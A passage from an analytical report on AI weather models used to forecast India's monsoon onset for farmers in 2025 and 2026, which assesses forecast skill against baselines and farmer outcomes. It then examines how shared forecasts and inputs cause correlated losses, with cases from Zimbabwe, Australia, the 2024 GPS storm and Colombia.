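| NeuralGCM (Google) | AI with a physics core | Some skill to about 20 days; chosen for 2025 |
| GenCast (Google DeepMind) | AI | Some skill to about three weeks, but about 100 times slower than other AI models |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | AI | Worse than the average date at 16 to 30 days |
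| FuXi | AI | Predicted no onset at all in some years |
| FuXi-S2S | AI | Not openly available; only three years of test data |

No model was best on every measure and in every region. With six test years, the researchers could not rank them reliably.

The researchers counted a predicted onset as a false alarm if it was more than three days off, or more than five days off at the longer range. By that measure, most models did about as well as the average onset date up to 15 days ahead. This result needs some care because the test left out the dry-spell condition, which would have required rain forecasts for a further 30 days. Instead, the researchers counted the first wet spell after 2 June, the median date of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala. That removes about 74% of false starts. The rest count as real onsets, so a model could be scored as correct for predicting rain that is followed by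 a dry spell that ruins a sowing.

The models were also overconfident. NeuralGCM, for example, produces dozens of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and the share that have an onset in a given period is the forecast probability. Onsets occurred less often than these probabilities implied. In the invented example, a farmer who sees a 15% chance of a false start will sow, but if the true chance is 30%, it is better to wait.

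### Hindcasts for 1965 to 1978

The monsoon starts only once a year, and most of the AI models had trained on weather from 1979 to about 2018, which left few years for a fair test. India's rain records go back much further, so the researchers ran hindcasts for 1965 to 1978, adding 14 seasons that most of the models had not trained on. This is practical with an AI model because the same version that will be used in practice can quickly produce decades of forecasts.

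The models looked better in these older tests, even though the starting data were weaker because there were few satellite observations before 1979. The average date was about a day less accurate as a forecast when the older years were included, which made the models look better by comparison. A similar effect kept R² from showing the larger errors of 2012 in the US yield models.

### What a farmer already knows

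The average date is also a weak standard because it ignores what has happened so far in the season. Suppose the average is 15 June and no rain has come by 26 June. A forecast based on the fixed historical record still gives most of its probability to dates that have passed, which any farmer can already rule out.

Aitken and colleagues built a baseline that takes this into account. They first turned past onset dates into a smooth curve of probabilities for each area. As the season goes on, they remove the dates that have passed and scale up the rest:

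P(starts next week, given no start yet) = P(starts next week) / P(not started by today)

For an area near 18°N, in the south of the country, the fixed record gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by 26 June, the updated baseline gives 42%. These figures imply that, out of every 100 past years, the rains had started by 26 June in about 79, started the following week in 9, and came later in 12. The updated baseline counts only the 21 years in which the rains had not started by 26 June, and 9 out of 21 is about 42%.

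This makes a large difference when researchers calculate how good a forecast is. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Suppose that the true chance is 42%. The fixed record then has an average score of

0.42 × 0.91² + 0.58 × 0.09² = 0.353

and the updated baseline has 0.244, where lower is better. That is an improvement of 31%, without any information beyond a look out of the window. A weather model tested against the fixed record could get credit for the same improvement.

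Some farmers take an official forecast at face value, so one that is less accurate than what they already expected leaves them worse off. Aitken and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition for sending out a forecast, requiring it to beat the updated baseline.

Beyond one week, the AI models on their own did not meet this condition. NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were less accurate than the updated baseline. Correcting their overconfidence helped, but the baseline still did better on some measures at longer lead times and over all four weeks together. The dry-spell condition is a more basic problem. To predict the start of lasting rain 15 days ahead, a model has to forecast rain for 45 days, and to predict it 30 days ahead, it has to forecast rain for 60 days. Current AI models cannot do that. The earlier finding of skill up to 15 days is still correct, but it came from comparing the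 models with fixed climatology, using a simpler definition of onset.

### How the researchers combined the forecasts

The 2025 system used three sources for each area and week: AIFS, NeuralGCM and the updated baseline. A formula called multinomial logistic regression turned them into the chances of an onset in each of the next four weeks, or later. In simplified form, for week k,

ln( P(week k) / P(after week 4) ) = a + b·B + c·A + d·G + e·B·A + …

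B is the updated baseline's probability, converted to log odds. A and G are the largest five-day rain totals in the AIFS and NeuralGCM forecasts, minus the amount needed for an onset in that area. The full formula also includes the driest ten-day periods in both forecasts and more products like B·A.

As in the formula for French wheat losses, the products make the effect of one input depend on another. If AIFS predicts a wet spell in early June, when rain often stops again, the chance of a real onset rises only a little. A similar wet spell in late June raises it more, because the rain is more likely to last. The weights also change with lead time, so a rain forecast for next week can count for more than the historical record, and a forecast four weeks ahead can count for less.

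A simple average of the three sources cannot do this. For 2000 to 2024, the combined model beat every fixed-weight average, even one whose weights the researchers chose afterwards to fit those years. In the 1965–1978 test, the best average did slightly better than the combined model on one of three measures.

The gains shrank quickly with lead time. One week ahead, the combined model's Brier score was about 25% to 30% better than that of the fixed record. About ten percentage points of this came from knowing that the rains had not yet started. Over all four weeks, the improvement on the fixed record was only 5% to 10%. The combined model beat the updated baseline up to four weeks ahead, or up to three weeks ahead in the 1965–1978 test.

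These figures may be somewhat too favourable. The researchers fitted the full formula's 150 or so adjustable numbers on 25 monsoons. They tested each year with a version fitted on the other years, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because they also used these years to choose the form of the model. AIFS and NeuralGCM had also trained on many of the same years. The 2025 season was a cleaner test because the researchers publicly archived each forecast as they made it.

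### Text messages in 13 states

The ministry sent the forecasts to 38.8 million farmers in five regional languages through its farm messaging service, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026). Precision Development, a non-profit that gives farm advice by phone, designed and tested the wording with farmers. The state of Odisha sent voice messages to nearly a million more farmers, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, whose researchers led the evaluation of the models.

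Each forecast covered a square two degrees wide, or roughly 220 km, so the ministry could not send every farmer one for their own village. The forecasts gave the chances by week, not by day. The project left out areas where the start of the rains varies a lot within a square and areas where dry spells often follow the first rain. This makes sense for a new service, but as a result some of the farmers most exposed to false starts received no forecast. The skill figures come from the areas that the researchers selected, so they may not apply to the ones left out.

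Some forecasts also came too late to tell farmers when the rains would start. The ministry kept sending forecasts to each area until IMD had declared the monsoon's arrival over at least half of it, but IMD's definition of arrival differs from the farming definition used in the forecasts. In seven of the 28 squares that received messages, the monsoon had already begun by the farming definition before the first message went out. The researchers left these late messages out of their evaluation because they do not show how accurate the model is, but they do matter for judging the service.

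### The pause of 2025

The monsoon reached the Indian mainland on 24 May 2025, eight days early. By 29 May it had stopped moving north, and it didn't advance again for more than two weeks. According to the University of Chicago institute, many people further north had expected an early season because of the early start in the south. Anyone who sowed on that assumption risked a false start.

Forecasts from AIFS and NeuralGCM that started on 20 May predicted the heavy rain in the south and the nearly three dry weeks that followed in central India. The table gives their average scores for central India over all forecasts from 2 May until the rains began. Climatology here is the average onset date, and the miss rate is the share of onsets that a forecast failed to predict.

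| Lead time | Measure | Climatology | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 days | Average error (days) | 6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1–15 days | False alarms | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 1–15 days | Miss rate | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| 16–30 days | Average error (days) | 6 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| 16–30 days | False alarms | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| 16–30 days | Miss rate | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

Up to 15 days ahead, both models were clearly better than the average date. Beyond 15 days, AIFS was worse than the average date on all three measures, while NeuralGCM was better on two. The maps from 20 May therefore show what the models can do, but they are not typical of forecasts at that range.

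The combined forecasts that farmers received had Brier scores about 20% better than the fixed record, compared with 5% to 10% in 2000–2024. Aitken and colleagues note that the forecasts were about as accurate as in a normal year, so the larger gain came from the fixed record doing unusually badly. That is still a good result, since the forecasts kept their accuracy in a year when the historical record was a poor guide. But it covers only one season, and neighbouring squares shared the same pause, so it amounts to far fewer than 21 separate tests.

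### How to tell whether a forecast helped

Aitken and colleagues argue that a single-season trial cannot measure the benefit of the forecasts, however many farmers take part. Such a trial would send forecasts to some farmers and not to others, then compare their harvests.

Suppose a forecast gives a 40% chance of a long dry spell, and farmers respond by planting a hardy variety that earns 50 more than the usual one if the dry spell comes and 10 less if it doesn't. The average gain is 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 10 = 14. But a trial in one season will find either a gain of 50 or a loss of 10, because the dry spell comes to everyone or to no one. Adding more farmers would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 14. To get close to 14, researchers would have to repeat the trial over many seasons and regions.

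Average income can also be the wrong measure. If the chance of a dry spell is only 10%, the hardy variety loses 4 on average, but a farmer who could not survive a failed harvest may still be right to plant it. That farmer's real goal is to avoid ruin, and both yield and profit are proxies for it.

The researchers propose counting how many farmers change a decision because of a forecast. If the forecast is calibrated, includes what farmers already know and is clear to them, a farmer who changes plans expects to be better off for it. Decisions are also easier to measure than harvests, which depend on many other things.

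The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on its conditions. A badly calibrated forecast also changes farmers' decisions, and counting changed decisions would then measure harm, so the forecast's accuracy still has to be checked separately. The count also doesn't measure how much each farmer gains. And the researchers assume that one farmer's decision does not affect another's income, which may not be true when millions of farmers act on the same forecast and prices change as a result.

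In follow-up surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31% to 52% of farmers had changed their plans because of the forecasts, according to the Press Information Bureau. They mainly changed when they prepared the land and sowed, and which crops and inputs they used. This suggests that many farmers read the messages and took them seriously, but it is weaker evidence of how many benefited. The government's account does not include the number of farmers surveyed or describe a comparison group, and results from two states may not represent all 13.

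Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, told the University of Chicago institute that the forecast led him to prepare earlier and switch to more profitable crops because he expected a long enough season. The survey matters more than the harvest because, if the forecast was calibrated, his switch was reasonable even if a dry August had later ruined the crop.

An earlier trial in the state of Telangana provides stronger evidence that forecasts change what farmers do. Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues studied about 250 villages, giving some a local forecast of the monsoon's start about a month ahead and comparing them with the rest. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on inputs. The Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, the University of Chicago group behind the 2025 evaluation,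 reports substantial savings and averted losses. Farmers who plant less before a bad season will harvest less, so measuring only yield would have made some of these savings look like a failure.

The trial supports the idea behind the 2025 programme, but it does not measure the programme's benefits because it tested a different forecast, in one state, before the AI system existed. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-directs the initiative, estimated that AI weather forecasts probably bring farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. He gave this figure before the follow-up surveys, so it is not a measured result of the 2025 season. A high ratio is plausible because text messages cost very little, but it depends on the average gain per farmer, which the surveys did not measure.

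### The official system of 2026

In May 2026 IMD launched a forecast of the monsoon's progress for 3,196 blocks, the administrative areas below districts, in parts of 15 states and one union territory. The system combines physics-based weather models with AI and gives probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). Its definition of onset, which resembles the one from 2025, requires five days of continuous rain and no long dry spell in the next 30 days.

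A block is much smaller than the squares used in 2025, so the forecasts can be more useful to a farmer but are harder to get right. According to Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* (2026), the system covers most of Rajasthan and Gujarat. These states are in the dry north-west, where false starts are most common.

The minister for earth sciences said the system's margin of error was around four days. It is not clear whether this is an average or an upper limit, or how far ahead it applies. In 2025, AIFS and NeuralGCM had average errors of 2.3 and 2.5 days for forecasts up to 15 days ahead, but 6.8 and 4.9 days for longer forecasts. The minister was describing a different system, but it would be surprising if any of the three had the same margin of error across all four weeks.

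The forecasts reach farmers partly through the states. Telangana planned to send them as text, voice notes and images in local languages, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. Development Innovation Lab–India, which worked on the 2025 programme, is evaluating the Telangana service.

### A late monsoon and a dry June

IMD also continued to issue its separate forecast for Kerala. On 15 May 2026, it expected the monsoon to arrive there by 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, 2026). The monsoon arrived nine days later than forecast, on 4 June (India Meteorological Department, *Southwest Monsoon has set in over Kerala, today the 4th June, 2026*, 2026).

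This error in the Kerala forecast is not evidence against the block system, which covers other states and predicts a different event. But farmers may not have distinguished between the two, and anyone who heard in the news that the monsoon would be early had a reason to prepare early, as in 2025.

The monsoon then stalled again. By mid-June, rainfall was 38% below normal nationally and 62% below normal in central India, according to The Pioneer's *Bracing for a below-average monsoon* (2026), which attributed the shortfall partly to a strengthening El Niño. Rainfall was 40% below normal in June and 4% above normal in July, according to *June–July 2026* by Sharma (2026) of the private forecaster Skymet. On 31 July, the India Meteorological Department (2026) still expected El Niño to strengthen for the rest of the season.

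A long dry period followed in August. Skymet put the season's final rainfall deficit at 13%, and *Monsoon-2026* (Sharma, 2026) describes the season as India's first monsoon drought in nine years. *Monsoon 2026 report card* (Dayanidhi, 2026) gives a deficit of 12% up to 29 September, with deficits of 24% in the south and 60% in the north-eastern state of Meghalaya. Odisha had 30% more rain than normal.

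IMD's forecast for the whole season was quite accurate. In April it predicted that rainfall would be 92% of average, and it later lowered this to 90%, according to IANS's *IMD forecast of El Nino helped govt prepare for weak monsoon* (2026). The actual figure was 87% or 88%. El Niño alone would not have justified such a confident forecast of a weak monsoon, because the monsoon was below normal in only seven of the 16 El Niño years since 1950.

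But a good seasonal total does not help much with sowing. A farmer who sowed in early June 2026 and one who waited until July had very different seasons under the same national total. By mid-July the area sown was 16% smaller than a year earlier (Shagun, *These are the 111 districts the government flagged as vulnerable*, 2026). Some farmers may have waited because of the block forecasts, but most would have had to wait anyway, so the figure is not evidence for or against the system. On 21 August, 117 of the 262 districts the government had flagged as vulnerable were still short of rain (Hindustan Times, *Vast swathes of farmlands still short of rain despite late spells*, 2026).

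### No published check of the block forecasts

As of early December, the India Meteorological Department does not appear to have published a comparison of its 2026 block forecasts with the rain that followed, though it may still do so. Its report on the 2025 monsoon includes a check of its forecasts at several time scales, from a few hours to the whole season. Until the block forecasts get a similar check, nobody outside the department can say whether the new system anticipated the dry June.

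A useful check would compare each Wednesday's probabilities with an updated baseline. This matters especially in a late year such as 2026, when the average onset date had passed without rain in many blocks, so a comparison with the fixed record would make almost any forecast look good. The check should also report results separately for each week of lead time and count the blocks where rain began and then stopped.

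Even then, the blocks in 2026 could not all count as separate tests of the forecasts, because the same stalled monsoon kept hundreds of them dry at once. It takes many seasons to check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, although a single season can show that a system failed badly.

### AI weather models and record-breaking extremes

Two studies from 2025 tested how well AI weather models predict weather more extreme than any in their training data. In one, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared AI models, including GraphCast and FuXi, with the European centre's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model was more accurate at nearly all lead times. The AI models tended to underestimate how extreme the events were, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

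Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from the training data of an AI model called FourCastNet. The model predicted ordinary weather as well as before, but it could not accurately forecast the most powerful storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. The yield models in the 2012 drought similarly had data from hotter counties, but it was not enough for accurate predictions. Sun and co-author Pedram Hassanzadeh also took part in the Indian benchmark.

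The success of 2025 is consistent with these findings. The monsoon's pause was unusual in its timing and length, but each day of a three-week dry period is quite ordinary, and the models had many such days in their training data. The onset forecast also depends on whether rain passes a threshold. If a model predicts 150 mm for a wet spell that brings a record 300 mm, the error is serious for a flood warning, but the predicted onset date can still be right.

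A record El Niño tests the forecasts differently because it can change when the rain comes. The 2026 El Niño, which became the strongest on record by late that year, was still growing when the monsoon was due. Neither AI model in the 2025 system receives current ocean temperatures. AIFS does not use ocean temperatures at all. NeuralGCM needs them for the whole forecast period, but they are not available in advance, so the researchers gave it the historical average for each day of the year. Both models start from the current state of the atmosphere, which already reflects some of El Niño's influence. That may be enough for a week or two, but the missing ocean data could matter more in the third and fourth weeks.

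The updated baseline has the same gap because it treats all past years alike, with or without an El Niño. For a model that doesn't use ocean temperature as an input, part of El Niño's effect is a relationship shift. More training data may not help much here either. The project's version of NeuralGCM was trained on data from 2001 to 2018, which included only one very strong El Niño, in 2015–16.

On this evidence, IMD had good reason to include physics-based models in its 2026 system. Zhang found that such models were better at predicting extremes, although the results do not cover rain. Masiwal and colleagues found the European physics model about as good as the best AI models at predicting the monsoon's start. Aitken and colleagues planned to publicly archive their own model's 2026 forecasts during the season, which would let researchers test at least that model on the dry June.

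## Many farms, one signal: southern Africa in 1997, Australia in 2023 and the 2024 GPS disruption

India's monsoon forecasts reached 38.8 million farmers in 2025. The forecasts were good that year, but bad ones would have reached just as many farmers. A farmer who sows too early on a hunch loses one crop, but if millions sow too early because of the same forecast, lenders, insurers and the government have to deal with all the losses in one season.

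### Why errors do not always average out

Suppose n farms each rely on a yield forecast with a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and the errors of any two farms have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the number of farms grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. The table shows the result for 1,000 farms and a σ of 20%.

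| Correlation between farms (ρ) | Typical error of the average | Number of independent farms with the same average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.1% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 6.4% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 11.0% | 3 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 1 |

If forecast errors have a correlation of 0.3 between farms, an insurer with 1,000 farms is about as well protected as one with three unrelated farms. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the chance that the forecasts are at least 10% too high on average is about 18%, compared with practically zero if the errors are uncorrelated.

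An individual farmer would not notice the difference, because the error on any one farm is 20% in every row. A tool can therefore be better for each farmer and worse for the insurer. Suppose farmers replace their own guesses with a shared tool that reduces the typical error from 20% to 12%, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 between farms. The average error is then 8.5%, compared with 0.6% if the guesses were independent. But farmers in one district see the same weather and talk to each other, so their guesses are probably correlated too. If that correlation is 0.2, their average error is 9.0%, and the shared tool is slightly better for the insurer as well.

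A test on the 2012 US drought shows how much yield models can differ in this respect. The random forest's typical error in a single county was only about a fifth larger than lasso's, but its average error over all counties was about six times lasso's.

Errors can be correlated across farms because the farms share a model, an input or a market. The model used for Malawi's drought insurance in 2016 contained a wrong assumption about maize that affected the estimate for every district. A second model with different assumptions might have revealed the error. A second model doesn't help when the error is in an input that both models use, such as a seasonal forecast or a satellite signal.

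A shared market can cause losses even when the forecast is perfectly calibrated and each farmer uses it sensibly. Suppose a cattle farmer can sell a steer now for 100, or keep it and earn 120 if it rains and 60 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is 50%, keeping the steer earns 90 on average, so selling is better. But if every farmer in the region sells and the price drops to 70, they would have done better on average to keep their cattle.

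### Southern Africa, 1997–98: a drought that mostly did not come

A strong El Niño developed in 1997. Two of southern Africa's worst droughts of the twentieth century had come with the El Niños of 1982–83 and 1991–92, so forecasters had good reason to expect another drought.

In September 1997, southern Africa's forecasters met in Kadoma, Zimbabwe, and agreed on a single seasonal forecast because competing forecasts had previously left officials unsure which to trust. For January to March, they gave Zimbabwe a 50% chance of below-normal rain, 35% of near-normal and 15% of above-normal. Anthony Patt, who later ran a forecasting project in Zimbabwe, describes these events in *Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers*, published by Tudor Rose.

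Without a forecast, each of the three outcomes has about a 33% chance. The forecasters had raised the chance of a dry season by half, to 50%, so a season that was not dry was equally likely. According to NOAA, the published outlook gave probabilities for each part of the region and strongly advised users to ask their national weather service how to interpret them.

Much of this never reached the farmers. The media reported that the "mother of all El Niños" was coming and warned of catastrophic crop failures. Banks restricted credit, and many farmers took the forecast to mean no rain at all, as Patt explains in the Tudor Rose account. Many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their land, by choice or because they could not borrow. *Zimbabwe (17 November)*, a bulletin from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that the official advice was instead to plant early and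 use drought-resistant seed.

The rain that followed was near normal in Zimbabwe. *The 1997/98 Summer Rainfall Season in Southern Africa. Part II* (Lyon and Mason, 2009) reports that only 18% of the land across southern Africa had January–March rainfall in the driest third of its historical range. The figure was typically about 52% in earlier El Niños and is, by definition, 33% in an average year.

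Zimbabwe's maize harvest still fell by a third, from 2.2 million tonnes in 1997 to 1.47 million in 1998, according to FAO. In March 1998, a joint report with the World Food Programme (FAO/WFP, 1998) estimated that farmers had planted maize on 25% to 30% less land than the year before. At the 1997 yield, the missing area would have produced 0.55 to 0.66 million tonnes, or 75% to 90% of the shortfall. The smaller planted area therefore explains most of the loss, and yields per hectare fell only a little.

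That is an upper limit on the effect of the drought warnings, because FAO/WFP attributed the reduction in planting to both the warnings and the late rains, without separating the two. If each caused half of the reduction, the warnings account for roughly 40% of the shortfall. Zimbabwe's currency also lost almost 70% of its value against the US dollar in late 1997, which may have made fertiliser more expensive and credit harder to get.

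Comparing the country with its neighbours helps a little, since forecasters had warned of drought across much of the region. The table uses FAO/WFP's mid-season figures.

| Country | Rain early in the season | Area planted compared with the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | Started early in the south | At least similar |
| Malawi | Late | Similar or slightly smaller |
| South Africa | Irregular, especially in December | Maize down about 12% |
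| Zimbabwe | Late, and erratic in the south | Down 25–30% |
| Botswana | Sparse until December | Much smaller |
| Lesotho | Erratic and below normal until December | About a third as large, before some late planting |

Planting fell most where the early rain was poor, which suggests that farmers responded to the rain they saw as well as to the warnings they had heard. Malawi is a partial exception, because its rains were late but its farmers planted nearly as much as usual. The warnings seem to have done most damage where planting was already difficult for other reasons, although six countries are too few to be sure.

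The losses also spread through trade. FAO/WFP expected the region's cereal harvest to fall by only 8%, but expected its exports to fall from 1.9 million tonnes to 0.65 million, mainly because South Africa and Zimbabwe would have less to sell to their neighbours.

### Whether the forecast was wrong

Lyon and Mason tested whether anyone could have predicted the rain of early 1998. They gave three models of the atmosphere the observed sea temperatures, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Only 3 of the 58 simulations had a dry area as small as the real one. Three other models, which also simulate the ocean and started from conditions in November 1997, did slightly better, with 3 of 27 runs producing a dry area that small. Even the models that tended towards wetter conditions may have been partly right for the wrong reasons, because none of them reproduced the low-pressure area over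 Angola that brought much of the rain.

The researchers concluded that the rain may have been largely unpredictable months ahead, unless the models share a fault in how they respond to sea temperatures. On this evidence, a 50% chance of a dry season was a reasonable forecast. Most of the avoidable damage came from people treating a dry season as nearly certain.

The season was not good everywhere. Zambia's maize harvest fell by 43%, and FAO's *Foodcrops & Shortages 09/98* (1998) attributes the drop to weather related to El Niño. FAO/WFP had warned in March that waterlogging could reduce yields there, so too much rain may have caused some of the damage.

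Zimbabwe's weather service faced widespread criticism afterwards for having misled people. Patt and colleagues later tested whether farmers could understand a probability forecast. Almost 100 subsistence farmers from seven communities placed bets on a modified roulette wheel. In one game, a bet on maize paid 5 Zimbabwe dollars if the wheel landed on good rains and nothing if it landed on drought, while millet paid 3 and 2. If p is the chance of drought, maize is the better bet when

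5(1 − p) > 3(1 − p) + 2p

which means p must be below 50%. The farmers changed their bets as the researchers changed the wheel. In a simpler game with one clearly better colour, almost all of them placed some bets on the worse colour at first. By the end, nearly 60% of the women and just over 30% of the men bet only on the better one.

This is good evidence that farmers can learn to use probabilities, though a game with small prizes is easier than a decision about a family's food. Understanding the 1997 forecast also would not have solved the credit problem, because a farmer still could not plant if the bank had refused a loan over the forecast.

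### Australia, 2023: cattle prices and a dry forecast

Australia had just had three years of La Niña, which is the opposite of El Niño and usually brings the country more rain. From March 2023 the Bureau of Meteorology, the national weather service, warned of a hotter and drier summer (Nason and Barker's *Did BOM's El Nino forecast bomb the 2023 cattle market?* (2024)). Its maps were deep brown from coast to coast, and journalists predicted a "super" El Niño in headlines. The Bureau formally declared an El Niño on 19 September (Tasmanian Times' *Declared El Niño Means Hotter, Drier Spring and Summer* (2023)).

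Farmers who expect to run out of grass sell animals while they are still in good condition. In 2023 so many sold that the Eastern Young Cattle Indicator, the main measure of cattle prices, fell by 60%. Sheep Central reports that the industry widely saw panic selling as the main cause. The head of Meat & Livestock Australia, the industry's marketing and research body, warned against "weaponising" forecasts to damage confidence.

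Then it rained heavily. Queensland's December rainfall was 22% above average, and Victoria had its wettest start to a year on record. Farmers who had sold cattle were left with more grass than their remaining herds could eat.

Farm Weekly's *Farmers question accuracy of BoM rainfall forecasts* quotes a farmer who said the Bureau had massively influenced the price fall. He gave the price of a young steer as A$11.92 per kilogram at the start of 2023 and A$3.49 in early November, a fall of 71%. The reported fall was 60%, which would mean a starting price of about A$8.70 if the final price was A$3.49. The A$11.92 may therefore come from an earlier peak, in which case more than a third of the fall in dollars happened before the first warnings in March.

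There are other reasons to doubt that the forecast caused the whole fall:

- The weather was already dry. Australia's Department of Agriculture (2023) reported at the end of August that soil moisture was declining in many cropping regions, and its *Weekly update* (2023) a month later recorded little or no rain in most of them. Some farmers would have sold without any forecast.
- Three wet years had probably allowed farmers to build up their herds, so there were more cattle to sell.
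- Prices had been historically high, and high prices often fall when supply recovers.

The dry forecast probably made the fall in price faster and deeper, because it gave farmers a reason to sell at the same time. But nobody can calculate from the price alone how much the forecast contributed, because it coincided with dry weather.

The Bureau defended itself by pointing to its outlook of 23 November, which gave neutral to increased chances of above-average rain across much of the continent for December and January. It had also advised people to expect severe thunderstorms and a risk of floods, according to Beef Central's *BOM defends El Nino forecast after widespread criticism*. This fairly answers the claim that the Bureau had predicted a dry December. But the outlook was little use to farmers who had already sold, because the price had been down to A$3.49 since the start of November, according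 to Farm Weekly.

The other defence is that one wet season does not prove a probability forecast wrong. A climate expert at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, explained that without a forecast a year is equally likely to be wet, dry or normal, and that an El Niño only makes a dry year more likely (Beef Central). If forecasters give a 70% chance of dry conditions ten times, they should expect about three seasons that are not dry.

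This is correct, but a bad forecaster could use the same defence. It takes nearly 40 independent seasons to distinguish a true 70% chance from a coin toss with reasonable confidence, so critics and defenders both need a long record. Errors also go the other way. In the winter of 2014, a forecast of above-average rain in Queensland led many farmers to plant in barely moist soil and keep their animals, and almost no rain fell.

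A better-worded forecast would have solved only part of the problem. A farmer who ignored the Bureau and kept every animal still lost more than half the herd's value, because other farmers were selling. CommBank's *El Niño brings fresh uncertainty for farmers* (2026) warned in June, as the current El Niño developed, that livestock prices could become volatile again. It also cited experts who said drought was not inevitable and farmers should plan calmly.

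### May 2024: a solar storm during planting

In the third case, a strong solar storm known as the Gannon storm disturbed the signals of GPS and other navigation satellites on 10 May 2024. Although the storm was unrelated to climate change or weather on Earth, it shows clearly what happens when thousands of farms lose the same input.

A GPS receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light. The ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas high in the atmosphere, slows the signal slightly. Receivers correct for the usual delay, but a solar storm changes the delay quickly and unevenly. An uncorrected delay of 33 billionths of a second puts the distance off by 10 metres, far more than the usual spacing between corn rows of about 76 cm.

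Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* reports that the worst disruption lasted about six hours, that conditions stayed unsettled for up to two days, and that errors reached 10 metres. The storm came when weeks of rain had already delayed planting. US farmers had planted 49% of their corn by 12 May, compared with 60% a year earlier, according to Farm Progress.

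Many farmers stopped planting. A chain of John Deere dealers told customers that the accuracy of some systems was "extremely compromised" and that anyone who had planted during the storm would have problems at harvest, according to 404 Media's *Solar storm knocks out tractor GPS systems during peak planting season*. Farmers who still used mechanical row markers, which scratch a line in the soil for the next pass, carried on as usual.

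Many other farmers assumed that their own equipment had broken until they talked to friends, because the last comparable storm was in 2003, when fewer than 10% of large farm machines relied on GPS. One Minnesota corn farmer told MPR News (2026) that her planter had no switch for manual operation, so a machine's design, as well as the loss of satellite signals, can prevent a farmer from taking over.

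Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, produced most of the loss estimates. They are based on the lower yield of corn planted late. If a farm loses half a day, every remaining field is planted half a day later. Suppose a farm has 1,000 acres left, each day of delay reduces yield by 1.5 bushels per acre, and corn sells for $4 a bushel. Half a day then costs $3,000 and two days cost $12,000.

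Griffin first estimated the loss to US agriculture at $500 million, a figure he called conservative and news reports have repeated ever since (Griffin). *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* gives an "assumed" loss of $565 million for midwestern crop farmers (Klaudt, 2025). A later scenario, assuming that farmers lost four hours and that the storm affected 75% of farms with precision equipment, puts lost corn production at 71, 247 or 424 million bushels, worth $282 million, $988 million or $1.7 billion respectively (Griffin).

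Estimates for individual farms vary just as widely. MPR News gives an average of $17,000 for affected farms in the High Plains, while *How will the GPS outage on May 10 affect US farm profitability* cites an earlier calculation of $2,684 for a lost half-day in the eastern Corn Belt. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because High Plains farms are often larger and some lost a couple of days.

All of these figures come from assumed delays and yield losses, not from comparing harvests on affected and unaffected farms. The number of farms at risk is also uncertain. Farm Progress reports that 70% of US farmers rely on GPS guidance, while Live Science gives the same figure for planted acres. The second is much more plausible, because automatic steering is common on large US crop farms but rare on small ones.

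For the farms that depended on satellite guidance, the correlation between failures was close to 1 while the storm lasted. Buying a different make of tractor would not have helped much, because its satellite signals would have passed through the same ionosphere. The row markers helped because they did not use those signals.

### Colombia, 2014: a shared warning that helped

A shared signal can also save many farms at once. In 2014, scientists at the International Center for Tropical Agriculture (CIAT) analysed ten years of weather and rice harvests in Colombia and used a computer model to predict a drought in Córdoba, a department on the Caribbean coast. Fedearroz, the rice growers' federation, advised farmers not to plant in the first of the year's two seasons, and 170 followed the advice, according to CGIAR's *Cracking patterns in big data saves Colombian rice farmers' huge losses*.

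The scientists had urged farmers to sow immediately, because they expected yields to fall by 3% for each week of delay. The advice to skip the season altogether came from Fedearroz, which had talked to farmers, and not straight from the model (Cariboni, 2014, *Colombia rice growers saved from ruin after being told not to*). The drought came, and farmers who had missed or ignored the workshops lost most of what they had planted, according to Howgego.

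The size of the benefit is unclear. The 170 farmers had 1,800 hectares between them.

| Source | Losses avoided | Per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Howgego | $3.8 million | $2,100 |
| CGIAR | $3.6 million | $2,000 |
| CCAFS | $1.7 million | $940 |
| CIAT | $3,000 per farmer, or $0.5 million | $280 |

The last two figures come from CCAFS's *Cracking patterns in big data saves Colombian rice farmers' huge losses* (another version of CGIAR's summary) and CIAT's *Confronting crazy weather in Colombia's rice crops*. CIAT describes its $3,000 as the production costs each farmer would have paid. That is very little for farms averaging more than 10 hectares of irrigated rice, so the figure may be for a smaller area. But the sources agree that farmers saved money, and the losses of those who planted support this.

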